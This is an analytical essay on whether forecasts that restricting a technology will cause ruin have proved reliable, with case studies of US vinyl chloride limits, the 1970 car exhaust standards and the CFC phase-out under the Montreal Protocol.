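# How reliable are forecasts that restricting a technology will bring ruin?

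## What these forecasts claim and how they can be checked

In May 1974 the United States government proposed removing almost all vinyl chloride from factory air. Manufacturers make PVC plastic from this gas, which had been killing their workers by causing a rare liver cancer. The plastics industry replied that the limit would make its plants virtually impossible to run. Consultants it had hired estimated that a shutdown could eliminate 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs, as the trade magazine *Electronic Packaging and Production* reported in *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* (1974).

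Many proposals to limit a technology draw warnings of ruin. Companies, scientists and officials have predicted that limits would lead to closed factories, hunger or defeat by a rival, and some people now make similar predictions about limits on artificial intelligence. The weight such a warning deserves depends partly on how earlier ones turned out, which is often hard to establish.

### The terms

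A restriction is a ban, limit, pause, phase-out or licence requirement that keeps people from developing or using a technology as they otherwise would. A forecast of ruin (or catastrophist forecast) is a prediction that a restriction will cause economic collapse, the end of an industry, mass death or national defeat. A prediction that a rule will merely be expensive does not count, though the same people often make both kinds of prediction.

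An ex ante estimate of a restriction's cost comes before the restriction takes effect. An ex post estimate comes afterwards and draws on what happened. The vinyl chloride dispute produced an ordinary ex ante estimate. The Snell Report, a study by engineers, put the price of vinyl chloride at 7.41 cents a pound and projected 12.71 cents if plants had to meet the proposed limit, according to the appeals court's opinion, Clark (1975), in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*. A price rise of 72 per cent is a serious cost, but many industries could survive one.

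Compliance cost is what regulated firms spend to obey a rule, mostly on buying and running equipment. Economists use "cost" more broadly. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) defines it as the greatest value of the opportunities that people give up. Some of those are forgone benefits, meaning goods that never appear because of the restriction, such as a drug that nobody develops. American agencies routinely estimate compliance costs, but the paper lists slower innovation and discouraged investment among the costs they typically leave out.

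The counterfactual is what would have happened without the restriction. Nobody can observe it, even years later, so an analyst working ex post has to estimate it and compare it with what happened under the rule. Every ex post estimate is therefore partly hypothetical too.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Every forecast of ruin has the form "if this restriction takes effect as worded and on schedule, then this will follow". If the restriction is dropped, reworded or delayed, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

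Some forecasts are easy to check because they include a number, the restriction they describe takes effect, and someone counts the result. Harrington and colleagues recount an estimate that a limit of 0.5 parts per million (ppm) on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, would force the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle. The government set that limit, farmers took steps to protect their herds, and three cows had to be destroyed.

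The vinyl chloride forecast was more complicated because it combined two conditional claims. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, estimated the effects of an immediate shutdown of every PVC resin plant in the country, with little time to find substitutes. It did not estimate the effect of the rule. Manufacturers claimed that the rule would cause the shutdown. In July 1974, a representative of Hooker Chemical testified that its plants could not operate at "no detectable level" of the gas, and predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs. The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign that collects failed warnings, reproduces the testimony. By October, Firestone was declaring that the final rule would "throw 2 million jobs down the drain", without mentioning the shutdown condition. *It's an Outrage*, which Lincoln (2013) wrote for the campaign group Public Citizen, quotes this statement. Its table of failed predictions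 lists the figure as up to 2.2 million jobs that "would be lost", also without the condition.

Governments often adopt a different rule from the one the forecast assumed. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, replaced its proposed limit of "no detectable level" with an average of 1 ppm over eight hours and allowed short peaks of up to 5 ppm. Plants that could not meet the limit through engineering could give workers respirators, but the proposal had allowed that too, so Lincoln is roughly right that OSHA barely changed the rule. Other agencies have changed theirs much more. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve rules, all of which the agency changed to cut costs while drafting them. When the United States banned the pesticide dinoseb, regulators let farmers use another chemical, paraquat, under an exemption, and the ban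 ended up saving money.

Delay has a similar effect, and a warning can prove wrong partly because it caused the delay. Harrington and colleagues describe how an industry predicts bankruptcies, the government postpones the rule, engineers use the extra time to find a cheaper method, and commentators then cite the low cost as proof that the industry raised a false alarm. If the rule had taken effect at once, the cost would probably have been closer to the original estimate. This is a fair defence of some failed forecasts, though extra time does not always help. The American programme of vehicle emissions inspections ran far behind its 1992 deadline and still cost substantially more than the government had expected.

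A forecast about a restriction goes untested if the restriction never becomes law, and largely untested if firms ignore it. Spending under OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens was far below expectations, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. The forecasters may have exaggerated, but low spending by plants that did not comply isn't evidence that they did.

Events unrelated to a restriction can also affect the outcome. Estimates of what it would cost to cut sulphur dioxide under the Clean Air Act of 1990 missed about two million tons of reductions that came from railway deregulation and other causes unrelated to the rule. A forecast from finance is harder to judge. In 1933 the president of the Investment Bankers Association warned that a new law making company directors liable for false statements in new share offerings was deterring investment so badly that it threatened "wholesale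 defaults". Lincoln (2011), in *Industry Repeats Itself*, judges the bankers wrong because the economy grew by an average of 14.1 per cent a year from 1934 to 1936. But the country was recovering from the Depression, and Congress had softened the liability clauses in June 1934. Share offerings did stay scarce through the 1930s and 1940s, as the bankers had predicted. Lincoln attributes this to the weak economy, the war and investors' distrust after the crash of 1929. That may well be right, but if outside events explain the scarcity, they may also explain the growth.

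Some forecasts are too vague to check. Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, said in 1934 that a bill to regulate exchanges would "destroy our security markets" and harm every important part of economic life. He gave no date and no measure of harm. A 1979 study by Chase Manhattan Bank was specific enough to be proved wrong. It forecast that fuel-economy standards for cars would eliminate 1.5 million jobs by 1984 unless the government relaxed them.

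The remaining difficulty is that a restriction may do its worst damage in forgone benefits, in which case factories stay open, compliance costs look modest and nobody records the loss. Harrington and colleagues report models of the whole American economy in which the long-run social cost of regulation exceeds direct compliance spending by 30 to 50 per cent. They add that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes, and that perhaps nobody can. The absence of visible harm is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than it sounds, although an unrecorded loss would do little to support a forecast of mass unemployment, which people would notice.

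### Why the before-and-after figure misleads

A hypothetical case shows why the counterfactual matters. A trade association forecasts that a new licensing rule will cost its industry 100,000 jobs. The industry employs 400,000 people when the rule takes effect and 380,000 two years later. Opponents of the rule say it destroyed 20,000 jobs, while supporters say the forecast was five times the actual loss. Both attribute the whole change to the rule, although employment might also have changed without it.

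Now suppose that a group of comparable industries, with no such rule, also employed 400,000 people at the start and lost 15,000 of them over the same two years, because of a recession. The regulated industry would probably have lost about 15,000 jobs anyway, so:

effect of the rule = 20,000 − 15,000 = 5,000 jobs lost

The before-and-after figure overstated the damage fourfold, and the forecast was twenty times too high. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

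The same error can also understate a rule's effect. If the comparable industries had gained 15,000 jobs, the rule would have meant 35,000 fewer jobs. If the regulated industry had grown by 10,000 jobs while the others grew by 40,000, the rule would have meant 30,000 fewer jobs even though employment in the industry rose. Growth after a rule is therefore weaker evidence than campaigners suppose. Lincoln answers the Chase Manhattan forecast by noting that carmakers sold 2.2 million more cars in 1984 than in 1979. Those sales make it hard to believe that the industry collapsed, but they don't show that the standards eliminated no jobs.

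The estimate of 5,000 lost jobs also depends on the choice of comparison industries. If the analyst had chosen industries that lost 25,000 jobs, the rule would appear to have created 5,000. And if customers moved from the regulated industry to the comparison industries, the rule kept employment there higher than it would otherwise have been, so the gap overstates the loss to the country as a whole.

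### Questions and verdicts

The same questions apply to any forecast of ruin:

- Who made it, and what did they stand to lose?
- What exactly did they say, hedges included?
- Did the condition come about, as worded and on time?
- What happened afterwards?
- What would have happened otherwise?

A forecaster with money at stake may still be right, and may know the most about the subject. Coleman, in *Do Corporations Cry Wolf?*, proposes testing a company's sincerity by comparing what it tells regulators with what it tells investors about the same rule. Coleman compared oil companies' statements about a federal requirement to blend ethanol into fuel, and found significantly more predictions of harm in their comments to the regulator than in their financial filings. One company told the regulator to expect "severe economic harm", while its parent told investors only that such rules were creating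 a strong market for biofuels. Ford's 1970 statements on car exhaust show a similar gap. Coleman acknowledges that companies may also play down risks to keep investors calm. The gap therefore shows that at least one audience heard a slanted account, and the truth may lie between the two.

Hedges matter because people drop them when they repeat a forecast. "Could" is weaker than "will", and "up to 2.2 million", read literally, includes zero.

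Four verdicts are then possible. *Ruin came* means that the restriction led to the predicted collapse or something close to its scale. *A real cost short of ruin came* means that the restriction caused identifiable losses that people had reason to mind, but well below what the forecaster described. *Little cost came* means that a fair comparison finds small losses or none. *Not tested* means that the condition never came about, or that nobody can separate the restriction's effect from everything else. The line between the two middle verdicts is a matter of judgement. For example, the 5,000 jobs in the invented case are 1.25 per cent of the industry, which may seem small to outsiders but not to the people who held those jobs. None of the verdicts settles whether a restriction was worth having. The deaths of thirteen workers by the time OSHA issued the vinyl chloride rule count in favour of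 the rule, regardless of its cost.

The forecast that the vinyl chloride rule would close the plants failed. The rule took effect in April 1975, after the court had pushed the date back three months. In August the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich announced a process that met it, and the industry expanded through the 1970s. The most likely verdict is therefore "little cost came", though growth alone doesn't show whether the cost was small or moderate. The estimate of 1.7 to 2.2 million lost jobs was *not tested*, since no general shutdown happened. The outcome was not obvious beforehand. Clark accepted that the plants would not be able to reach 1 ppm for every class of job, and *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975), in the Environmental Law Reporter, found the medical case ample but criticized the judges for hardly examining whether the industry could comply.

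### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Most people encounter these forecasts in collections, usually compiled by people who have taken a side. The Cry Wolf Project's web page *Quotes* describes its contents as the "false predictions and hyperbole" of people who opposed protective laws, so a warning that came true would not belong there. Such a list shows that false warnings happen, but not how often, because that requires counting the accurate ones too. Totals can also mislead. Lincoln's table in the 2013 report adds up to 55.8 million jobs "lost or threatened", but 43 million of those come from a single entry on removing lead from petrol.

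Opponents of regulation keep their own collections. Harrington and colleagues observe that people who think governments underestimate costs tend to cite whole programmes that swelled, above all Superfund, the American scheme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Those who think governments overestimate costs prefer single rules that turned out cheap. Failed prophecies serve the opponents as well. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists four, among them Bertrand Russell's odds of three to one against human survival to the end of the century and Paul Ehrlich's famines of the 1970s, and argues from them against a pause in AI development. These are forecasts of harm from carrying on rather than from restriction, but Bailey selects them in the same way and includes no warning that came true. (No such list could ever include a correct forecast of human extinction.)

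Even specialists overestimate how well these cases are documented. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts to find rules with good estimates from both before and after. Some of the experts believed that detailed evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers could not find it for several of the rules the experts recommended. Systematic reviews reduce this problem by deciding in advance which rules qualify.

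Even a thorough and unbiased collection of forecasts would be distorted, because governments are more likely to go ahead with a restriction when they disbelieve the forecast of ruin, and to weaken or abandon it when the forecast convinces them. If officials can tell sound warnings from unsound ones at all, sound warnings will be underrepresented among the forecasts tested by restrictions that took full effect, and forecasters will look less reliable than they were.

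## Car exhaust limits in the United States, 1970

The American limits on car exhaust show how a forecast can weaken the restriction it describes. Carmakers warned in 1970 that the limits might stop them from making cars. The government postponed the limits, partly because of such warnings, and the industry survived a milder version. Campaigners now cite the warnings as false alarms, but that description fits only some of them.

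### What the law required

Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970. The Senate passed its version by 73 votes to none, according to the Congressional Record (1970), and President Nixon signed the law that December. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel, which helps form smog) than 1970 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due in 1976. Each car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

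No carmaker had a production car that could meet the limits, and Congress knew it. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls such laws technology-forcing, meaning that legislators set a standard beyond existing technology to make an industry develop the technology to meet it. Congress set the limits but let the companies decide how to meet them. It also allowed the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if the companies had made a good-faith effort to meet them, the technology was still not available and a delay was essential to the public interest.

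The table gives the limits in grams per mile. The figures come from the EPA's April 1973 decision (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973) and from Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), a history written for the transport department.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
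| Limit for 1970–71 | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| Limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| The Act's limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| The Act's limit for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim 1975 limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim 1975 limit, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |

### What Ford and General Motors predicted

In a September 1970 response to the bill, reproduced in Autocar, Ford warned that some of the changes "could prevent continued production of automobiles after 1 January 1975". Even if production continued, it said, the changes could raise prices hugely and "do irreparable damage to the American economy". Ford was firmer about the deadline, saying that however much it spent, "we do not think we can do it by 1975".

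The version that circulates is shorter and stronger than Autocar's. The Cry Wolf Project attributes it to Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, and credits an article in *The New Republic*. In this version Iacocca warns that the bill could stop carmakers from making cars, and calls it a threat to the whole economy and "to every person in America". The quotation omits the date and refers to "this bill" rather than "some of the changes in this bill", so a reader cannot tell that Ford was objecting to particular provisions and a deadline. The words about every person in America do not appear in Autocar's text, though Iacocca may have said them on another occasion. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* also quotes a trade association as telling senators that manufacturers "would be forced to shut down". That quotation contains no hedge, but one could have been cut at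 either of its two ellipses.

General Motors (GM) made a milder prediction in 1970. Its president, Edward Cole, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, that meeting the limits "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required". In the letter, which appears in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970), Cole compared the task to mass-producing moon rockets but did not mention a shutdown. He expected GM to meet the looser limits for 1975 that the government had already proposed.

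GM's warning of a stoppage came later and concerned catalytic converters, exhaust canisters in which a catalyst turns pollutants into harmless gases. Ernest Starkman, a GM vice president, said that if the company had to introduce them "across-the-board on 1975 models", "it is conceivable that complete stoppage of the entire production (system) could occur". The Cry Wolf Project labels this as congressional testimony from 1972 but dates it 17 March 1973. The later date is more likely. When Starkman appeared before a Senate subcommittee in March 1972, GM had not yet chosen a catalyst, and his prepared statement, in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972), contains a request for more time but no such warning. He was probably addressing the EPA, which opened hearings on 12 March 1973 at which a central question was whether to put converters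 on every car in a single year.

The words "conceivable" and "could" make this forecast of ruin about as weak as one can be. It also applies only if every 1975 model gets a converter.

### How the warnings changed the rule

Five carmakers applied for the one-year suspension in early 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all that May. No company had yet run a car that met the limits for 50,000 miles, but he thought they still had time. Four of them appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court told him to reconsider. In *International Harvester Company*, Leventhal wrote for the court that the risk of "grave economic consequences" from wrongly refusing a delay outweighed the modest harm that one more year would do to the air, and that Ruckelshaus needed a high degree of confidence before he could refuse again.

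That made the carmakers' case much easier to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown would do a hundred times as much harm as a year of dirtier exhaust. Delay would then do less expected harm whenever the chance of a shutdown was above about 1 per cent, so a forecast of ruin could justify delay even if it was very probably wrong.

Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings. His staff adjusted the companies' test results for outdated parts and unsuitable fuel, and ran a quarter of a million calculations to simulate the official tests, aiming for figures they could hold with 95 per cent confidence. They estimated that GM could certify cars accounting for at least 93 per cent of its sales, Ford 55 per cent, American Motors and International Harvester 26 per cent, and Chrysler none. The figure for the whole industry was 66 per cent, which Ruckelshaus considered too low to satisfy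 basic demand.

Ruckelshaus also worried about manufacturing. The industry expected to sell at least ten million 1975 cars, and nobody had mass-produced the kind of converters they would need. He wrote that he might have discounted this fear if only the carmakers had voiced it, because they had an obvious interest in exaggerating the difficulty. But Walker Manufacturing, which made converter components, expressed the same fear in the strongest terms. Because Walker stood to lose business from a delay, its testimony deserved more weight than the carmakers' warnings, and it seems to have decided the matter.

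On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus suspended the limits for a year and set the interim limits shown in the table. The California limits were strict enough to require converters on every new car sold there, about a tenth of the national market. Most models sold elsewhere did not need them. Ford and GM had suggested starting in California, but Time reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed", and that Henry Ford II thought it "extremely doubtful" that his company could meet the interim limits without "expensive, untried catalysts" on most of its cars. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called the decision a capitulation to the industry.

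### What happened to the 1975 cars

Ruckelshaus had expected converters on about 10 per cent of the cars sold outside California, but carmakers fitted many more. By March 1975 GM had them on 85 per cent of its cars, as Constance Holden reported in an article for *Science* that appears in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975). GM had therefore almost met the condition of Starkman's forecast, largely by its own choice. Holden mentions no stoppage and writes that GM "loves" its catalysts. This result counts heavily against Starkman's forecast, even though the test was easier than the one he had described, since GM could leave the converter off a model that gave trouble.

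Holden's account of GM's predictions is less reliable. GM had offered to fit converters to its 1975 models in California and objected to fitting them everywhere at once, but she recalls the company saying in 1973 that converters on those models were "really out of the question".

The best figure for the cost per car is a forecast. In 1973 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the emission controls on a 1975 car with a converter would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 car, including $57 for the converter. Across ten million cars, that is $1.6 billion a year. Drivers also had to buy unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst. Chrysler expected this to add 4 cents to the price of a gallon, while a consultants' study that Ruckelshaus found better documented put the extra production cost at under a quarter of a cent.

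Fuel economy turned out better than the companies had expected. At the 1973 hearings, their forecasts ranged from a possible slight gain at GM to a loss of up to 5 per cent at Volkswagen. Holden reports that buyers saved more on fuel than the converter cost them. Engineers had previously cut emissions by detuning engines, which wasted fuel. With a converter cleaning the exhaust, they could tune engines for efficiency again. Part of the saving therefore came from regaining fuel economy lost to earlier limits, and a comparison with a car that had no emission controls would be less favourable.

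The Act had required cuts of 90 per cent from the 1970 limits for both carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon. The interim national limits required cuts of only 56 per cent and 63 per cent respectively, roughly two-thirds of what Congress had intended. Holden gives a higher figure, 83 per cent of the final goal, but that number appears to be the reduction from cars with no controls.

Sales are harder to interpret. The 1975 models reached showrooms in the late summer of 1974, during a recession and less than a year after the Arab oil embargo began. Chrysler lost $73.5 million in the last quarter of 1974, and anyone comparing results before and after the exhaust limits would attribute the loss to them. Expensive fuel and the recession are a more plausible explanation, but the method described earlier cannot confirm it because the rule covered every new car in the country. Comparing sales in California,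 where the limits were stricter, with sales elsewhere could show the effect of the stricter limits, but not the effect of the limits as a whole.

In a White House memo of July 1975, officials estimated that the postponed limits would eliminate 57,000 to 228,000 jobs if they took effect in 1978. They relied on the industry's own estimates that the required systems would add $150 to $340 to the cost of a car and cause a fuel loss of 10 to 20 per cent. The memo is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Clean Air Act Amendments (2)*. The 1975 equipment cost about as much as the cheapest of those systems and did not waste fuel. By the same rough reasoning, it might have eliminated tens of thousands of jobs at most, a real loss but far less than the end of car production.

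The industry had recovered well before the original limits took effect. In April 1978, a trade columnist in Automotive Fleet expected sales of nearly 15 million cars and trucks, about as good as the year before (*American Love Affair With Automobile Is Hardly on the Rocks*). This was only one observer's guess, but such sales are hard to reconcile with irreparable damage.

Some of the predicted trouble did occur. Chrysler had told the EPA that converters would fail in use and expose it to enormous recall bills. In November 1978 the EPA ordered the company to recall all its 1975 vehicles with converters and either of two engine sizes. Chrysler challenged the order in court. The limits may also have held back cleaner engines. Holden describes a study by Columbia, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which warned that a strict timetable would tie carmakers to the converter and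 leave them too little money to develop such engines. Johnson points to a benefit that nobody had foreseen when Congress set the limits, which is that work on emissions led engineers to put computers in cars during the 1980s.

### The delays after 1973

Ruckelshaus's suspension was due to end with the 1976 models. In December 1973, during the oil embargo, the Senate debated a bill to extend it by another year, and one senator proposed adding two (Congressional Record, 1973). By early 1975 the law required the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon cuts in 1977, and by that summer officials were calling them the 1978 standards. President Ford asked Congress to freeze the interim limits until 1981. The four big carmakers supported him with an advertisement in all 1,800 American daily newspapers, according to *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page*.

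Forecasts of ruin do not fully explain why the timetable was relaxed. The Robert MacNeil Report's *Clear Air Debate*, a television programme, attributed the change to the energy crisis and the recession. The forecasts had also become less severe. In 1970 Ford had spoken of an end to production, but by 1975 the carmakers were warning that they would have to drop some models, and White House staff were estimating the effect on jobs. In their notes, the staff advised officials not to rely on the argument that the technology was unavailable.

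A filibuster killed one set of amendments in 1976. The amendments that passed in 1977 delayed the hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams until the 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 grams until the 1981 models, and they loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0. Early in 1975 a GM vice president had called the three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once, "a theoretical possibility". In 1976 a Volvo with one passed a certification test at the limits that Congress had first set for that year. Dexter writes that such systems also gave better fuel economy than most alternatives, although only four-cylinder cars used them then.

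### Was the industry right about the date?

The predicted ruin did not happen. Companies kept making cars after 1 January 1975, under interim limits that were costly but not ruinous. However, Ford's forecast as worded was *not tested*, because the limits it described did not apply on that date. The warnings helped to delay those limits, which did not fully apply for at least another five years.

The industry was arguably right about the date. Ruckelshaus had refused a delay once and had no wish to help the carmakers, but his own staff could vouch for only 66 per cent of sales, a cautious minimum. Companies could not legally sell cars that failed certification, so enforcing the original limits might have left Chrysler with almost nothing to sell for a year unless Congress intervened. Ruckelshaus believed that the technology would probably have passed, but that was weak justification for putting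 a large employer at risk. Most of the National Academy's committee also thought a year's delay would be "prudent".

Japanese cars are the usual counterexample to the claim that carmakers could not meet the 1975 limits. Every Honda that the EPA tested met them "with ease", Ruckelshaus wrote. Honda had redesigned the combustion chamber so that the engine burned fuel more cleanly and needed no converter. It also modified a Chevrolet Vega, a small American car, which then met the limits and used less fuel. Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, met them with a rotary engine that used 15 to 17 per cent more fuel than a conventional one. These results refute any claim that nobody could build a compliant car by 1975, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that Detroit could not build ten million. Honda did not think that American companies could produce cars with its engine by 1975, and Ruckelshaus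 accepted that refitting their factories would take considerably more than five years.

The carmakers forecast that they would fail to meet the limits, but the outcome also depended on how hard they tried. Chrysler, the company furthest from meeting the limits, spent about a third as much on emissions per dollar of sales as Ford and GM did. The government was also partly to blame, because a 1969 legal settlement barred the carmakers from sharing their emissions research, as Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*. GM tried harder than Chrysler and made quick progress. In March 1972, none of its experimental systems had met the limits for 50,000 miles. A year later, three of the six cars in its latest test fleet had done so, and two more had come close.

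An earlier episode gives some reason to doubt the industry's estimates of how soon it could act. In March 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state approved four devices, three of them converters from independent firms. The approvals allowed it to require controls within a year. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

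## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments tightened their restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, whereas American limits on car exhaust ended up later and looser than Congress had planned. In 1987 governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States then moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. Most of the early cost forecasts therefore assumed a milder restriction than the one that took effect.

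### Why CFCs looked hard to replace

General Motors developed CFCs in its laboratories in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them as Freon. They were cheap and non-toxic. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how their uses spread from refrigerators to air conditioning, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

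By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had found several possible replacements, but all of them were too toxic or too expensive. Customers also owned billions of dollars of equipment designed for the old gases. CFC-22, a less harmful related gas that DuPont already made in quantity, could replace CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners, but only if manufacturers redesigned the machines.

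### The forecasts

In 1975 a DuPont spokesman estimated that industries directly connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. These figures measure the size of the industries and are not a forecast that all those jobs would be lost. DuPont argued that restrictions would impose substantial costs on the whole economy, a much weaker claim than the forecasts of ruin about vinyl chloride.

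Government-sponsored estimates were lower still. In *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, a study from the research institute RAND, Palmer and Quinn (1981) expected a cap to cause up to 2,000 layoffs, because some makers of foam packaging might go out of business. They also expected higher prices to transfer up to twelve times the cost of the cap from CFC users and their customers to other parts of the economy. Economists don't count such a transfer as a loss to the country, but it is still a loss to the firms that pay it. In a second RAND study, *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) examined about 100 ways to cut emissions from uses other than aerosols. Nine seemed feasible without serious harm to the national economy.

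The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), published just after the treaty, gave the most detailed official estimate of the cost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published the highest estimate shortly before American production ended, in Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*. Lieberman forecast very high costs but not ruin, writing that the phase-out "may well be the single most expensive environmental measure taken to date".

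| Estimate | Restriction assumed | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Quinn, 1981 | Production capped at the 1980 level | $275–342 million over 1980–1990 |
| EPA, 1988 | Use frozen at the 1986 level | $7–19 billion to 2075 |
| EPA, 1988 | Use halved, as in the treaty | About $21 billion to 2075, if users adapt quickly |
| EPA, 1988 | American use cut by 80 per cent | $24–65 billion to 2075 |
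| Competitive Enterprise Institute, before 1996 | Production ended by 1996 | $44.5–99.4 billion over a decade, for cooling alone |

The EPA's figures are present values, which give later costs less weight than earlier ones. Its last two options also include a freeze on halons, a group of firefighting chemicals. The think tank's figure covers fewer uses and a much shorter period, so it exceeds the EPA's by more than it appears to in the table, though it is also based on a stricter rule.

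### From aerosol bans to the end of production

Companies began abandoning CFC aerosols before the federal government acted. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other makers of consumer goods followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the EPA banned them for all but essential uses. American consumption of CFCs fell by half and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith's (1998) study of the company's ethics.

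In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its rules to other uses. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose this. The proposal soon lost momentum, partly because new scientific reports predicted an ozone loss of only 2 to 4 per cent. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, far larger than any model had predicted.

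Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It froze CFC use at 1986 levels from July 1989, and cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by half from July 1998. It also required members to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, as the United Nations Environment Programme explained in a draft report (UNEP, 1989).

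Governments used these reviews to tighten the treaty. In London in June 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to create a fund for developing countries. President George Bush announced the 1995 deadline for the United States in early 1992. *Use of Ozone Depleting Substance* lists further amendments in Copenhagen in 1992 and Vienna in 1995.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont came out in favour of a worldwide limit on CFCs in September 1986, a year before the treaty. It said current emissions posed no immediate danger but conceded that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It thought alternatives could be available in volume in "roughly five years" with the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulators had yet provided. DuPont had stopped spending on substitutes in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were legal, so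 the lack of substitutes, a main argument against restriction, was partly a result of CFCs being unrestricted.

DuPont's executives attributed the change to science, and the timing partly supports their account. In mid-1986 two of the company's scientists ran models of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. In February 1988 DuPont was still telling senators that severe cutbacks would be "unwarranted, counterproductive and irresponsible". The following month a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week management decided to stop making CFCs altogether.

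But DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs earned poor profits and made up only about 2 per cent of its sales. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Harrington and colleagues mention DuPont's patents on promising substitutes as another possible motive. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had effectively made its choice in 1986, when it saw that a treaty could create a market for expensive replacements and that strict American rules were likely anyway. Scientific findings probably determined when DuPont acted, and the prospect of better profits made those findings much easier to accept.

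DuPont's later warnings matched its new interests. It planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand with HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do. Environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs too. In response, a company spokesman urged Congress in 1990 to be "sceptical" of claims that other technologies were ready, but Congress limited HCFCs anyway.

### How users replaced CFCs

Each use needed its own solution:

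- Aerosol makers switched to propellants that contain no chlorine.
- Some foam makers also found blowing agents outside the CFC family.
- Electronics firms, which had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, changed to water-based cleaning or to processes that left nothing to clean. They did this without waiting for DuPont's substitute, and so destroyed the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.
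- Carmakers adopted HFC-134a, a new refrigerant without chlorine, for air conditioning. Makers of other cooling equipment relied partly on HCFCs, and recycled CFCs helped to keep old machines running.

The new refrigerants were expensive, but the gas is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Some substitutes were cheaper to use than the chemicals they replaced. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) assumed that one group of substitutes would require $172 million of new equipment and then save $17 million a year, enough to recover the investment in about ten years.

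Government rules were also an obstacle. The Center for Public Environmental Oversight's *Operation Ozone Shield* (1992) attributed a substantial share of industrial emissions to military procurement standards, based on the 100 plants that reported the largest CFC-113 releases.

### Forecast and realised costs

The most careful comparison is *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000). James Hammitt had co-written one of the forecasts, in *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, 1986). He compared estimates of marginal cost, the cost of giving up one more kilogram, with the prices buyers later paid. If a factory can do without a kilogram of CFC at a cost of $3, it won't pay more than $3 extra to get one, so when CFCs are scarce, the price should rise by about as much as it costs users to give up the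 last kilogram.

Hammitt's findings only partly support the view that the costs of restricting CFCs were exaggerated. Estimates published in May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 but modestly too low for CFC-113, even though electronics firms found replacements for it quickly. Estimates published in August 1988 appear to have been too low for CFCs generally. The EPA's analysis dates from that month, and its staff had revised the figures to include emerging technologies, which may have made them too optimistic.

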